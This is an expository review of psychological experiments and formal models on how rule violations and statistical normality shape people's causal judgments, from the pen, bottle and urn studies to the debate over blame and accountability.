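Some events contribute to an outcome only by stopping something that would have prevented it, as disabling a safety device can contribute to harm. Philosophers call this double prevention. O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, tested how people judge it with a scene in a crowded bar. Mike accidentally knocks over a bottle. Jack is about to catch it when Peter bumps into him, and the bottle spills. The spill required both Mike's and Peter's actions, but people rated Mike as much more of a cause, with an average of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for Peter.

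In the two other versions, Peter pushes Jack on purpose, but the versions differ in how normal it would have been for Jack to catch the bottle. When Jack is a skilled juggler with the bottle in easy reach, the average ratings were 0.69 for Mike and 0.60 for Peter. When Jack is slow and can hardly reach it, they were 0.80 and 0.53. Mike and Peter behave the same way in both versions, and Jack always fails to catch the bottle. The versions differ only in how easily people can imagine him succeeding. An event that never happened can therefore affect who counts as the cause, which would be hard to explain if people considered only what actually led to the spill. The experiment had 626 participants after exclusions.

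O'Neill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,086 people and five new stories. In one, James gets tired after doing paperwork because a barista secretly gives him decaffeinated coffee. James either drinks coffee every day after lunch, which makes the blocked event normal, or almost never drinks it. When the blocked event was normal, the average causal rating across the five stories was 0.82 for the person who blocked the preventer (here, the barista) and 0.67 for the other factor (the paperwork). When it was abnormal, the averages were 0.71 and 0.73. The shift went in the predicted direction, but the stories differed widely. With an abnormal blocked event, people rated the blocker much higher in a story about lactose and the other factor much higher in a story about allergies. Normality explains changes in ratings within a story better than it explains baseline differences between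 stories.

### Where normality seems not to matter

In all the cases above, each factor either was necessary for the outcome or would have been enough to produce it alone. In pre-emption, by contrast, one cause forestalls another that would otherwise have produced the same outcome. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first and shatters it. If she had missed, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later.

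Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, points out that when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, everyone says Suzy broke it. It seems not to matter how often either of them throws rocks or whether either had permission. He cites an experiment by Patricia Cheng and others with simulated collisions, in which the frequency of the causes had no effect on judgments about pre-emption. Ratings were at the top of the scale for the cause that got there first and at zero for the other. In experiments on causal selection, by contrast, the favoured factor usually gets a higher rating than its rival, but neither rating is at an extreme.

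The experiment, which was unpublished when Woodward described it, tested frequency rather than rule-breaking. His claim that permission makes no difference rests on his own judgment about the case, but it is hard to disagree with, since throwing rocks illegally wouldn't lead anyone to say that Billy broke the bottle. If Woodward is right, norms can influence which of the factors that contributed to an outcome people choose as its cause, but they can't turn a factor that contributed nothing into a cause. People could then judge that Suzy broke the bottle without considering any norms.

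### How solid the findings are

Few researchers dispute that norms influence causal judgments. Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, note that researchers now mostly argue about why. Inflation has the most support because it appears in nearly every experiment above, with people, wires, dice and balls. Gill and colleagues' large samples make supersession about as secure, but Kominsky, Icard and Knobe all worked on that study, so it is not an independent check on their earlier findings.

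Deflation is a smaller effect with a shorter research record. The adults in Ozdemir and Walker's study preferred the normal cause in all three disjunctive tasks, which provides some independent support. Woodward also reports that Gerstenberg and Icard's study of colliding balls, which asked people to choose between two explanations, gave largely the same results as the ratings.

Choices and ratings are not interchangeable. As Kominsky and colleagues observe, if people choose the rule-breaker over someone else, we can't tell whether they consider the rule-breaker more of a cause or the other person less of one. Other wordings may remove the effect of norms altogether. Woodward's example is a question Cheng has used, in which people judge how likely a factor would be to produce an outcome if no other causes were present. The answer shouldn't depend on how common the factor is, because that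 isn't part of the question.

Most of the evidence consists of single answers to short written stories, given by people on sites like Mechanical Turk and Prolific who were paid a few cents or a dollar. Several of the studies accepted only people in the United States. Icard and colleagues excluded 110 of the 480 people in their experiment on unlikely events because they answered simple questions about the story wrongly, so some participants evidently read carelessly or found the stories confusing. The effects also appeared in the experiments that used videos. But a person judging a real injury usually has to work out what depended on what and which norms applied, whereas participants in these experiments were told both in advance.

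## Models of how causal strength is computed

Causal strength is a number for how strongly people judge a factor to have caused an outcome. Icard and colleagues derived their formula for it from a hypothesis about how people answer questions such as whether the professor caused the problem with the pens. They suggest that people imagine the story several times, test the professor's part in it each time, and answer according to how often that part passes the test.

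### Imagining the factor absent or present

Each time, people first imagine either that the professor takes a pen or that he doesn't. The more normal they consider it for him to take one, the more often they imagine him taking it.

If they imagine that he doesn't take a pen, they check whether his act was necessary. They keep everything else as it was that Monday, including the assistant's pen, and see whether the receptionist would still have run out. If they imagine that he does take one, they check whether his act was sufficient. This time they don't keep the assistant's pen fixed. They imagine afresh whether she takes one, again in proportion to how normal that would be, and see whether the pens run out. A successful check counts as 1, a failed check counts as 0, and the causal strength is the average. Over many repetitions, the average approaches:

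strength = P(C=0) × necessity + P(C=1) × sufficiency

C is 1 if the factor in question is present and 0 if it is absent. P(C=1), or P(C) for short, is the probability that people imagine the factor as present, and P(C=0) is 1 − P(C). Necessity and sufficiency are the probabilities that the factor passes the corresponding checks.

P(C) represents how likely people are to imagine C, which can differ from how likely they think C is. Professors in the story usually take pens, so a reader should expect Professor Smith to take one, but the model assumes that the rule still makes readers inclined to imagine him leaving the pens alone. People tend to imagine normal alternatives, as they did for Mr Jones's drive home, and Icard and colleagues cite a finding that people consider an alternative more relevant if it follows the rules. But these findings don't show that people run through a series of imagined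 cases before they answer, and Icard and colleagues did not test whether they do.

They treat the two checks differently because, like Woodward, they think a cause need only have been necessary in the actual circumstances but should have been sufficient even if circumstances had been somewhat different. In the pen story, if people held the other person's act fixed in both checks, the professor's act and the assistant's would always pass. Both would get a strength of 1, so the model would treat them as equal causes, as Hall does.

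### From the formula to the effects

In a conjunctive structure, let A be the other factor. The outcome never occurs without C, so the necessity of C is 1. If C is present, the outcome occurs only if A is present too, so the sufficiency of C is P(A). The formula becomes:

strength = (1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × P(A) = 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A))

In a disjunctive structure where both factors were present, the outcome would have occurred without C, so the necessity of C is 0. C is enough by itself, so its sufficiency is 1:

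strength = (1 − P(C)) × 0 + P(C) × 1 = P(C)

If readers of the pen story imagine the professor taking a pen with probability 0.2 and the assistant with probability 0.9, the professor's causal strength is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98, and the assistant's is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28.

If someone imagines the story ten times, the professor leaves the pens alone in eight of them on average, and his act passes the necessity check each time. He takes a pen in the other two, and since the assistant takes one 90% of the time, his act passes the sufficiency check an average of 1.8 times, for a total of 9.8 out of 10. The assistant leaves the pens alone only once, so her act passes the necessity check once. She takes a pen in the other nine cases, but the professor takes one only 20% of the time, so her act passes the sufficiency check 1.8 times, for a total of 2.8. The professor scores higher because people mostly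 imagine him not taking a pen, and in a conjunctive structure an act always passes the necessity check.

The effects of normality follow from the two formulas. In a conjunctive structure, a lower P(C) raises the strength of C as long as P(A) is less than 1 (abnormal inflation), and a lower P(A) reduces it (supersession). In a disjunctive structure, the strength is just P(C), so a less normal factor is less of a cause (abnormal deflation). P(A) isn't in the disjunctive formula, which fits the finding that Billy's disobedience hardly affected Suzy's rating when one person was enough to set off the motion detector.

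One older measure of causal strength subtracts the probability of the outcome without a factor C from its probability with C. In a conjunctive structure, where the outcome also requires a second factor A, the result is P(A). This gives supersession but no inflation, because C's own normality makes no difference. Another measure subtracts the overall probability of the outcome from its probability with C. It gives both effects in conjunctive structures, but in disjunctive ones it equals (1 − P(C))(1 − P(A)), so a rule-breaker would be more of a cause there too. Icard and colleagues found no existing measure that produced all the effects known at the time, and none of those they compared predicted deflation.

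Woodward is impressed by how well the formula fits but thinks its weights need a better justification. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already defined a measure that combines necessity and sufficiency, with nearly opposite weights. Necessity counts for more if the factor and the outcome often occur together, and sufficiency counts for more if both are often absent. Pearl's measure gives the probability that a factor is both necessary and sufficient, but it incorrectly predicts people's answers about disjunctive structures. Icard and colleagues defend their weights as a natural and simple way for a mind to work, which may be true but doesn't explain why the resulting number would be worth knowing.

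### When both people break a rule

The formula also accounts for the interaction between two broken rules that Gill and colleagues found, though nobody had it in mind when devising the formula. Suppose that a new rule lowers P(C) from a high value h to a low value l. In a conjunctive structure, the strength of C then rises by:

(h − l)(1 − P(A))

The rise in causal strength is larger when P(A) is smaller, so inflation should be greater when the other factor is abnormal too. If a ban lowers the probability that the professor takes pens from 0.9 to 0.2, his causal strength rises by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 when the assistant has permission and her probability is 0.9. It rises by 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 when she is also breaking a rule and her probability is 0.2.

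In one of Gill and colleagues' stories, a library has two copies of a new book by a best-selling author. Sam and Brook each leave with one, and a third reader finds none on the shelf. Each of them either borrows the book normally or, barred from borrowing because of late fees, slips it into a bag. Across the five moral stories, when Sam broke a rule, his rating as a cause rose by 2.30 points on the seven-point scale if Brook hadn't broken one and by 2.75 points if Brook had. In the stories about wires and organs, the corresponding rises were 0.98 and 1.55 points.

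The model predicts the direction of the effects better than their size. If ratings rise linearly with causal strength and people imagine a permitted act with probability p, forbidding one of the two acts raises the offender's strength by 1 − p times the drop in probability and lowers the other person's by p times the drop. With p = 0.9, as in the pen example, the professor would gain 0.07 and the assistant would lose 0.63. In the moral stories, however, an offence raised the offender's rating by 2.30 points and lowered the other person's by only 0.88. In the stories about wires and organs, the rise was 0.98 and the fall 1.49. The formula can match both patterns if people imagine a permitted act less than half of the time in the moral stories and a properly working part more than half of the time in the others, but the model does not explain why they would.

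The model treats rarity and wrongness alike, so the same interaction should appear when events are merely unlikely. Gill and colleagues looked for it in data from an earlier experiment by Adam Morris and others, in which people judged draws from urns containing known proportions of coloured balls. They found no sign of it in nearly 5,000 judgments. They suggest that the interaction may exist only for prescriptive norms, or that people who see exact proportions may treat the question as a mathematical puzzle instead of thinking about causes as they ordinarily do. The second explanation would reconcile the formula with the result, but it would also cast doubt on every other experiment with urns, including those that support rival models.

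### Ranking possible situations

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) start from structural equations like the one for the pens and rank possible situations by how normal they are, without using probabilities. A situation is a complete assignment of values to the variables, such as "the professor takes a pen, the assistant doesn't, and there is a pen left". To show that a factor was a cause, we need a situation without the factor in which the outcome doesn't occur, which they call a witness. A factor may have several witnesses, and Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to be more willing to call it a cause if its most normal witness is more normal.

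In the pen story, the witness for the professor is the situation in which only the assistant takes a pen, so everybody follows the rules. The witness for the assistant is the situation in which only the professor takes one. He still breaks the rule, and she doesn't take a pen even though she is allowed to and usually does. The professor's witness is more normal, so he ranks higher as a cause.

*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) summarizes a stricter version of the theory, in which a situation less normal than the actual one cannot be a witness. The assistant's only witness seems less normal than what happened, so on this version she isn't even a minor cause of the problem. This version fits the students' tendency to disagree that she caused it, but it is hard to reconcile with cases like Billy and Suzy's log-in, where people still give some credit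 to the person who followed the rules.

*Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), a companion paper by Halpern and Hitchcock, allows for situations that can't be compared in normality. This fits Bebb's worry that there may be no single scale on which to compare a rare act with a wrong one. If two witnesses are incomparable, the theory doesn't rank the two causes, whereas Icard and colleagues' formula needs a number for each act. Halpern and Hitchcock also accept that normality makes actual causation partly subjective. They aren't troubled by this, because people who disagree about what is normal can still share the same equations, the "objective core of causation", and so agree on what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

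The theory has trouble with disjunctive structures. Suppose one person is enough to set off the motion detector, and both Billy and Suzy come in. The detector would have stayed silent only if neither had come in. That situation is the witness for both causes, so the theory predicts that they rank equally, however badly Billy behaved. But adults usually prefer the normal cause in such cases.

The theory also compares causes only within one story. Supersession is a difference between two stories in which Suzy does the same thing and only Billy's act changes. Gill and colleagues show that the theory could cover such differences if it had a numerical scale of normality that applied across stories. It would then even allow inflation to grow when both people break a rule, if the numbers satisfied a certain inequality. They leave open whether there is independent reason to think the numbers satisfy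 it.

### Correlation across imagined cases

Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, keep the idea that people imagine many versions of what happened, but give a different account of how people imagine them and what they then work out. They argue that people prefer alternatives that were likely beforehand and are also close to what happened. For example, if Alice draws two coloured balls from urns that contain mostly black ones, the most likely outcome was two black balls, but that is an odd alternative to think of first.

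A formula that Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp had developed to explain how people answer "what if" questions makes this exact. For each factor that doesn't depend on the others, the probability that people imagine it as present is:

s × (1 if it was present, 0 if it was absent) + (1 − s) × P(factor)

P(factor) is the ordinary probability of the factor, and s, the stability parameter, is the chance that people copy what really happened. If Alice draws a green ball that had a 1 in 10 chance and s is 0.5, people imagine her drawing it 55% of the time. An s of 0.73 best fitted Quillien and Lucas's own experiments.

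A factor's causal strength then measures how much changing it would change the outcome, averaged over the imagined versions. In simple structures, this is the correlation between the factor and the outcome. The model has no separate checks for necessity and sufficiency. Quillien and Lucas think people seem to care about both only because a factor that was necessary in the real case, or that usually suffices, tends to correlate with the outcome.

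Their model mainly concerns probabilities, but they expect broken rules to work in the same way, by changing what people imagine. With the same probabilities for the pen story as before, 0.2 and 0.9, and s = 0.73, people in the model imagine the professor taking a pen 78% of the time and the assistant 97% of the time. The correlation with the missing pens is 0.94 for the professor's act and 0.30 for the assistant's. Icard and colleagues' formula gave 0.98 and 0.28, so the two models give similar results for the pen story. Quillien and Lucas also reanalysed nine data sets from earlier studies, including one about how much each state Joe Biden won had caused his victory in the 2020 US presidential election, and both models fitted them well.

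The models differ on how two broken rules interact. Gill and colleagues compared them for 1,944 combinations of probabilities, using an earlier version of the correlation model that had no stability parameter. Icard and colleagues' formula made inflation grow in every combination, while the correlation model did so in 47%. The correlation model predicted at most a negligible interaction when breaking a rule had the same effect on both people's probabilities.

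### Drawing from urns

Quillien and Lucas needed structures with more than two factors to tell the models apart, so they invented games of chance. Participants played ten rounds to learn the rules, then saw the result of a round that someone else had won. They rated, from 1 to 9, the extent to which that player won because of each coloured ball.

In one game, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and needs at least three coloured balls to win. Two of the urns have one coloured ball in ten, and the other two have nine in ten. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single ball is necessary for the win. The first part of Icard and colleagues' formula is then 0 and the strength is P(C) × sufficiency, which favours the likely draws. But the 37 participants gave the unlikely draws higher ratings, averaging 6.45 against 5.35 for the likely draws. The correlation model predicts this preference.

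The next game had three urns, each with 20 balls, and the player needed two coloured ones. We can call the urns rare, even and common, since they had 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls. In one experiment, with 275 participants, the player drew a coloured ball from each urn. In another, with 267, the ball from the common urn was black. The average ratings were:

| What the player drew | Rare urn | Even urn | Common urn |
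|---|---|---|---|
| Three coloured balls | 5.67 | 6.57 | 5.20 |
| A black ball from the common urn | 7.44 | 6.42 | not rated |

When all three balls were coloured, people favoured the even urn, so they don't simply prefer the likeliest or the unlikeliest event. Quillien and Lucas explain that in most of the rounds people imagine, the player gets a coloured ball from the common urn and a black one from the rare urn, so winning depends on the even urn. When the ball from the common urn was actually black, people often keep it black in the rounds they imagine. The player then needs coloured balls from both other urns, and the rare urn is less likely to give one. The chances and rules were the same in both experiments, so people must have taken into account what actually happened.

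Icard and colleagues' formula makes the wrong prediction for the case with three coloured balls. If people imagine each draw in proportion to its real probability, the formula gives causal strengths of about 0.50 for the common urn, 0.48 for the even urn and 0.05 for the rare one, but participants ranked the common urn last.

Woodward thinks that a simpler explanation will do. With R, E and K for coloured balls from the rare, even and common urns, the condition for winning is:

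W = (R ∧ E) ∨ (R ∧ K) ∨ (E ∧ K)

Woodward suggests that people first treat this as a disjunctive structure and choose its most probable part, E ∧ K. They then treat that part as a conjunctive structure and choose its less probable factor, the even urn. If the ball from the common urn is black, it did not help the player win, so only R ∧ E remains, and the less probable factor is the rare urn. Both answers match the ratings, and the explanation requires only the familiar preferences for normal causes in disjunctive structures and abnormal causes in conjunctive ones. Woodward concludes that a parameter like s is unnecessary.

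His recipe also works for the game with four urns. The most probable winning set of three balls has two likely draws and one unlikely draw, and the recipe selects the unlikely one because it is the least probable. But the recipe fails in another of Quillien and Lucas's games, where the player needs an orange ball and at least one purple ball to win. The orange urn has a 95% chance of giving a coloured ball, one purple urn has a 90% chance and the other has a 5% chance. If all three balls are coloured, the most probable winning pair is the orange ball and the likely purple one. The recipe selects the purple ball because it is the less probable of the two, but participants rated the orange ball higher, at 7.44 against 6.17. They had a good reason to, because the player could have won with only one of the purple balls but not without the orange one.

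Icard and colleagues' formula captures this through its necessity check, and its predictions correlated more strongly with the average ratings in this game than the correlation model's did (0.98 against 0.80). There were 545 participants but only five average ratings to fit, so the difference is only weak evidence for the formula. No model did best in every game.

In the last experiment, 357 people watched videos of a game like pinball. A flipper at the top sends a ball left or right, and another flipper on that side either directs it into a bucket, which wins the game, or lets it fall off the screen. People rated the extent to which the player won because the top flipper sent the ball the way it did. The average rating was 7.11 when the flipper on the other side pointed away from its bucket and 4.95 when it pointed toward it, although the ball never went near that flipper. The direction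 that flipper usually pointed also made a small difference, as the correlation model predicted and Icard and colleagues' formula did not.

### Where the models fail

Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, used animations to test whether the usual pattern would appear when the causes were physical objects. As Woodward describes the set-up, balls A and B roll toward a third ball, E. On the way, each meets a blocker that sometimes stops it, and one blocker does so more often than the other. In the conjunctive version, E goes through a gate only if both balls hit it. In the disjunctive version, one is enough. After each animation, participants chose which of two sentences better described what happened, such as "Ball E went through the gate because A went through the blocker" or the same sentence about B.

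When both balls got through, participants showed the usual inflation in the conjunctive version and the usual deflation in the disjunctive one. When both balls were blocked in the conjunctive version, E stayed where it was. Either block was enough to keep E from going through the gate, so the structure is disjunctive for this outcome. Icard and colleagues' formula therefore predicts that people will choose the ball that is normally blocked, but participants chose each ball half of the time. None of the other theories that Gerstenberg and Icard considered predicted the full pattern either.

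Woodward suggests that people may choose the factor they would change if they wanted the same outcome again. Blocking either ball would keep E from going through, so they would have no reason to prefer one. But when both balls get through in the disjunctive version, either would be enough to move E, so people should again be indifferent. Instead, they preferred the ball that usually gets through. Woodward's explanation works only if people have different aims in the two cases. A simpler possibility is that a blocked ball is an absence, and that people think differently about why something failed to happen. The formula can't express this difference because it treats E staying put like any other outcome.

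*Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), by Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, tested models on a more complicated causal structure. The researchers taught 47 New York University students about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually produces B, and either B or C usually produces D. B and D can also occasionally occur without their causes. Each student made 56 judgments, some about what was likely in general, some about what would have been different in a particular mouse, and some about whether D was present or absent because of another hormone.

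All four models in the comparison measured causal strength by correlation and differed only in their assumptions about how people imagine alternatives. One was Lucas and Kemp's model with the stability parameter, and two were new models in which people start from what happened and move away from it in a limited number of steps. The fourth was a baseline that ignores what actually happened. Lucas and Kemp's model and one of the new ones fitted about equally well, and together they best described about 70% of the students. The baseline best described 21%, so a sizeable minority hardly seemed to take the actual mouse into account.

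The two best models' predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the average judgments about causes, but the correlation for individual students averaged only 0.73. The models also made some errors in predicting the averages. When a mouse had all four hormones, students agreed more strongly than the models predicted that D was present because of A, which could affect D only through B. The median stability parameter was 0.26, far below the 0.73 in Quillien and Lucas's experiments, and values ranged from nearly 0 to more than 0.75 across students. How strongly people hold on to what really happened seems to depend on the person and the task, so a value that fits one experiment can't simply be carried over to the next. Rehder and colleagues did not include Icard and colleagues' formula in the comparison, and it remains unsettled whether that formula or the correlation model does better in structures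 as complicated as this one.

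## Whether the effect comes from causal thinking or from blame

The models above assume that people's ratings measure how strongly they think a factor caused an outcome. But people who read the pen story know that the professor broke a rule and that the receptionist suffered for it, so when they agree that he "caused the problem", they may mainly be blaming him. Philosophers and psychologists have developed this suspicion into four explanations. These compete with *Cause and Norm*, which argues that norms affect causal thinking itself by changing which alternatives people consider.

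### Four explanations that involve blame

The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that a wish to blame distorts causal judgments. According to his culpable control model, people who think badly of someone exaggerate that person's part in a harm, because a bigger part would justify more blame. Livengood and Rose describe an experiment that Alicke, Rose and Bloom published in 2011. A man named Turnbull shoots a man named Poole in Turnbull's house. Poole is either a doctor looking after the house or an ex-convict who has broken in. Participants rated how much Turnbull caused Poole's death and how much he deserved blame. Poole's character affected the causal ratings, but not among participants who blamed Turnbull equally. Alicke and his colleagues concluded that character affects blame, which then affects causal judgment.

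Poole's character doesn't change what his death depended on, so causal structure can't explain the difference. But shooting a house-sitter is also a more serious norm violation than shooting a burglar, so Hitchcock and Knobe's account predicts the same result. Livengood and Rose acknowledge that many experiments can't separate sensitivity to norms from a desire to blame, and they think some version of both explanations could be correct.

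The philosopher Julia Driver suggests instead that people know the assistant was also a cause, but that saying so would be misleading because a question about who caused a problem sounds like a question about whose fault it was. This explanation fits the egalitarian view of causation held by philosophers such as Lewis and Hall.

Samland and Waldmann (2016), in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, compared the blame model and the alternatives account with a third explanation, which they prefer. They think "cause" can mean either that something contributed to an outcome or that somebody is accountable for it, and that readers choose the second meaning when a story is about a person who broke a moral rule.

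Sytsma, Livengood and Rose think the ordinary word "caused" already expresses something close to responsibility, so there is no misunderstanding. Their main evidence is that people rated habitual pen-takers as more of a cause than occasional ones. Sytsma and other colleagues later searched large collections of text and found that people most often use "cause" to assign responsibility for something bad. The same isn't true of "create", "produce" or "lead to".

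These explanations disagree about whether people make a mistake. Alicke holds that people's causal judgments are wrong, while Driver holds that the judgments are right but people's answers don't reflect them. On the other two views people answer correctly, though Samland and Waldmann think they are answering a different question from the one the experimenter meant to ask. All four explanations attribute the effect to someone being answerable for the outcome, so the effect should disappear when no one is.

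### Broken norms with nobody to blame

Reuter and colleagues point out that the professor's act was wrong in two ways, because it broke a rule and led to a bad result. Hitchcock and Knobe separated these two factors with a questionnaire that 3,422 people completed. In the drug story, an intern wants to give a patient a new drug for kidney problems and needs two signatures. The pharmacist checks that the drug is in stock and signs. The attending doctor knows that the drug can have dangerous side effects and that hospital policy forbids using it for kidney problems, but signs anyway. The patient recovers at once and suffers no side effects.

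Each participant rated one statement from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.9 for the statement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery and 2.5 for the same statement about the pharmacist's decision. Nobody can deserve blame for a recovery, so Hitchcock and Knobe concluded that the broken policy must have affected causal judgment directly.

The drug story is weaker evidence than it looks. The average of 3.9 is just below the midpoint, so participants didn't agree that the doctor caused the recovery, but only disagreed less than they did about the pharmacist. Alicke's model also allows for a desire to praise, which could apply to the doctor, whose risk turned out well. People can be responsible for good outcomes on the responsibility view as well.

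The same questionnaire included the story about the short-circuiting machine, in which the red wire is out of place. On average, people rated the statement that the red wire's touching the battery caused the short circuit at 4.9, and the statement about the black wire at 2.7. People are unlikely to want to punish a wire, so blame probably doesn't explain the difference. A defender of the blame model could reply that people rated the red wire higher because they blamed a careless electrician for putting it in the wrong place. But nobody was careless in the games with coins and dice, where unlikely events shifted the ratings in the same way.

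The 327 respondents who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy also showed the same pattern in both stories. Hitchcock and Knobe report the same pair of averages, 5.3 and 3.5, for each story but very different test statistics, so one pair of averages may be a misprint. They argue that trained philosophers are unlikely to confuse causation with something else. This is evidence against simple confusion but not against the responsibility view, because philosophers also speak ordinary English.

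### What the agent knew

Samland and Waldmann's best evidence comes from a story about two gardeners. Tom has Alex and Benni look after his plants, some separately and some together. Both use two fertilizers, A-X200 and B-Y33, until Tom reads that a mixture could damage the plants and decides he wants them to use only A-X200. Alex uses A-X200, Benni uses B-Y33, and the plants they share dry up. In one version, Benni decides to use the forbidden fertilizer. In the others, he picks it up by accident, Tom forgets to tell him about the change, or Alex lies to him to get him into trouble.

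Whether Benni broke Tom's instructions affected judgments about which gardener caused the damage, but not about which chemical did. What Benni knew also mattered. Both results fit the idea that people judge accountability when asked about a person and causal contribution when asked about a chemical. They seem to count against the alternatives account, because people who imagine Benni following instructions also imagine the plants without B-Y33.

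Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, replied that people may imagine alternatives in a more piecemeal way, considering what Benni could have done differently without considering that the chemical could have been different. To test this, they repeated the experiment with 610 people and analysed the answers of the 439 who had understood the story. Before the causal question, each participant said whether it was relevant to consider alternatives to what the gardener did, or to the chemical. Judgments of relevance and causation followed much the same pattern, correlating at 0.55 for the rule-breaker and 0.41 for the other gardener.

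This doesn't settle the matter, because "what Benni could have done differently" sounds like a question about fault. The next experiment is more convincing. An academic department has a vending machine with three levers. Professor Smith always pulls the red one and an administrative assistant always pulls the black one. Later, a student who needs a pencil for a test can't get one. In one version, faculty members may not take pencils. In another, everyone may use the machine, but the red lever, which should deliver only an eraser, also drops a broken pencil. Smith, who is new, wants an eraser and doesn't know about the fault.

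The researchers analysed answers from 258 participants. Those who read about the forbidden pencils tended to pick out the professor over the assistant but did not pick out the red lever. Those who read about the faulty lever tended to pick out the lever but not the professor. The lever malfunctioned regularly, so rarity can't explain why they chose it, and people didn't think it wrong of Smith to pull it. Kominsky and Phillips (2019), in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*, likewise found that malfunctions affect causal judgments about objects much as immoral acts affect causal judgments about people.

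Samland and Waldmann could answer that people also call faulty levers responsible for problems. But when "responsible" describes a lever, it means something like "the thing that went wrong and made the difference" rather than "morally accountable". The responsibility view then comes close to Hitchcock and Knobe's.

Phillips and Kominsky also directly changed which alternatives people considered. They gave 601 people the version of the vending-machine story in which nobody breaks a rule and nothing malfunctions, and asked some of them to think of another way the professor could have acted or the lever could have worked. This changed causal judgments in the same way as the broken rule and the malfunction had, although the story contained no wrongdoing that could explain the change.

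The alternatives account still has difficulty explaining why knowledge matters. Samland, Josephs and colleagues found that adults stopped blaming the hedgehog for the missing pens if it didn't know the rule, and Kirfel and Phillips found that the influence of broken norms depends largely on whether the person knew about them. It is plausibly harder to imagine Benni choosing the right fertilizer if nobody had told him which one was right, but the formula for causal strength doesn't imply this. The account needs the further assumption that people are more likely to imagine the forbidden act when the person doing it doesn't know the rule.

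### Learning causes from cases

Knobe has claimed that moral considerations pervade the basic ways people understand the world. If so, they should also matter when people discover causes for themselves. Danks, Rose and Machery (2014), in *Demoralizing causation*, tested this with this story. Smith hopes to make a cure for cancer from the last few dozen orchids of a rare species. His neighbour Jones, who hates him, steals a bottle labelled "poison" from a farmer and injects the contents into a hose in Smith's greenhouse. The farmer reuses his bottles, so the liquid may be poison, fertilizer or water.

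Participants then looked at 48 orchids one at a time and learned whether the liquid had reached each one and whether it died or flowered. They also saw an equivalent sequence in a neutral story about a doctor who wants to know whether a plant on a Pacific island gives villagers a rash. In one type of sequence, the effect occurred in 75% of the cases with the possible cause and 25% of those without it. Another reversed these figures, and in a third the possible cause made no difference. Participants rated the strength of the possible cause from −100 to +100.

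In a first experiment with 63 students and a second with 48 people, the ratings followed the sequences and did not differ significantly between the two stories. Participants in the first experiment blamed Jones heavily, with an average of 7.87 on a nine-point scale, but how much they blamed him did not predict how strong they thought the liquid was. The experiments would very probably have detected a moderate effect of the story, but they had only an 80% and a 68% chance, respectively, of detecting a small one.

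Danks and colleagues then gave other people the same stories without the cases, telling them only that most, about half or few of the plants had died or the villagers had rashes. This time people gave higher causal ratings in the story about Jones. The researchers concluded that norms influence a narrow kind of causal thinking that depends on verbal description, and probably don't influence how people learn causes from experience. *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* also reports that prescriptive norms lost their influence when participants learned about the causes trial by trial. On the accountability view, this happens because the cases make it clear that the question is about a mechanism.

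These results call for caution because the stories differed in more than morality, since a stolen bottle marked "poison" gives people some reason to expect dead plants. More importantly, participants judged whether a liquid kills orchids in general, with no rival cause to choose from. Hitchcock and Knobe's account concerns the choice among factors that all contributed to one event, and they accept that causal structure is egalitarian. The results therefore count against Knobe's broader claim more than against their account of causal selection. People can also learn from experience what is normal and use that to select a cause, as adults did after watching the spinning stars in Ozdemir and Walker's study.

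### "Caused" and "broke"

Most of the experiments test only the verb "cause", which ranks 135th among English verbs in a large collection of American texts. People usually describe causing something with more specific verbs, such as "put", "cut" and "kill". Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, tested whether norms also affect judgments of sentences with these verbs.

They rewrote the pen story so that it mentions only that the professor and the assistant each went to look for a pen, which leaves readers to infer who took one. In their next story, Mrs Smith is late for an appointment because she can't find the keys that her husband left in a dresser drawer. Either he had told her he would leave them there or she had always told him not to. In a third story, Alex and Benni each inject a mouse with a dose of poison that is lethal only when doubled, although one of them was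 supposed to inject an antidote. The average agreement, from 1 to 7, was:

| Sentence | Person kept the rule | Person broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Professor Smith caused the problem | 3.70 | 5.32 |
| Professor Smith took a pen | 5.97 | 5.82 |
| Mr Smith caused his wife to be late | 2.64 | 6.14 |
| Mr Smith made his wife late | 3.44 | 6.11 |
| Mr Smith put the keys in the drawer | 6.68 | 6.81 |
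| Alex caused the mouse to die | 3.58 | 5.83 |
| Alex killed the mouse | 3.65 | 5.80 |
| Alex injected the mouse with the poison | 6.00 | 5.56 |

Schwenkler and Sievers conclude that people use causal verbs in two ways. People use "took", "put" and "injected" to describe what happened, and norms don't affect whether they apply these verbs. They use "caused", "made late" and "killed" to judge who was responsible for something bad, and norms strongly affect those judgments.

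Most of the results in the table have a simpler explanation. The professor could take a pen and Alex could inject the mouse without anyone else acting, so there were no causes to select between. The missing pens and the dead mouse, by contrast, each depended on two people. Schwenkler and Sievers recognized this problem and tried to solve it with an animation. A circle and a square take turns jumping onto a platform, each when its own light turns green, and every jump throws a triangle into the air. At the end both jump at once, and the triangle flies higher than usual, falls and shatters.

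When the square jumped without a green light, 39% of participants said that the square alone caused the triangle to break, and 32% said that the square alone broke the triangle. Only 1% gave either answer when both lights were green. But 15% said that the square alone bounced the triangle into the air when it jumped without a green light, and 8% said so when both lights were green, which is not a significant difference. Even when the square jumped without a green light, most participants named both shapes for all three verbs.

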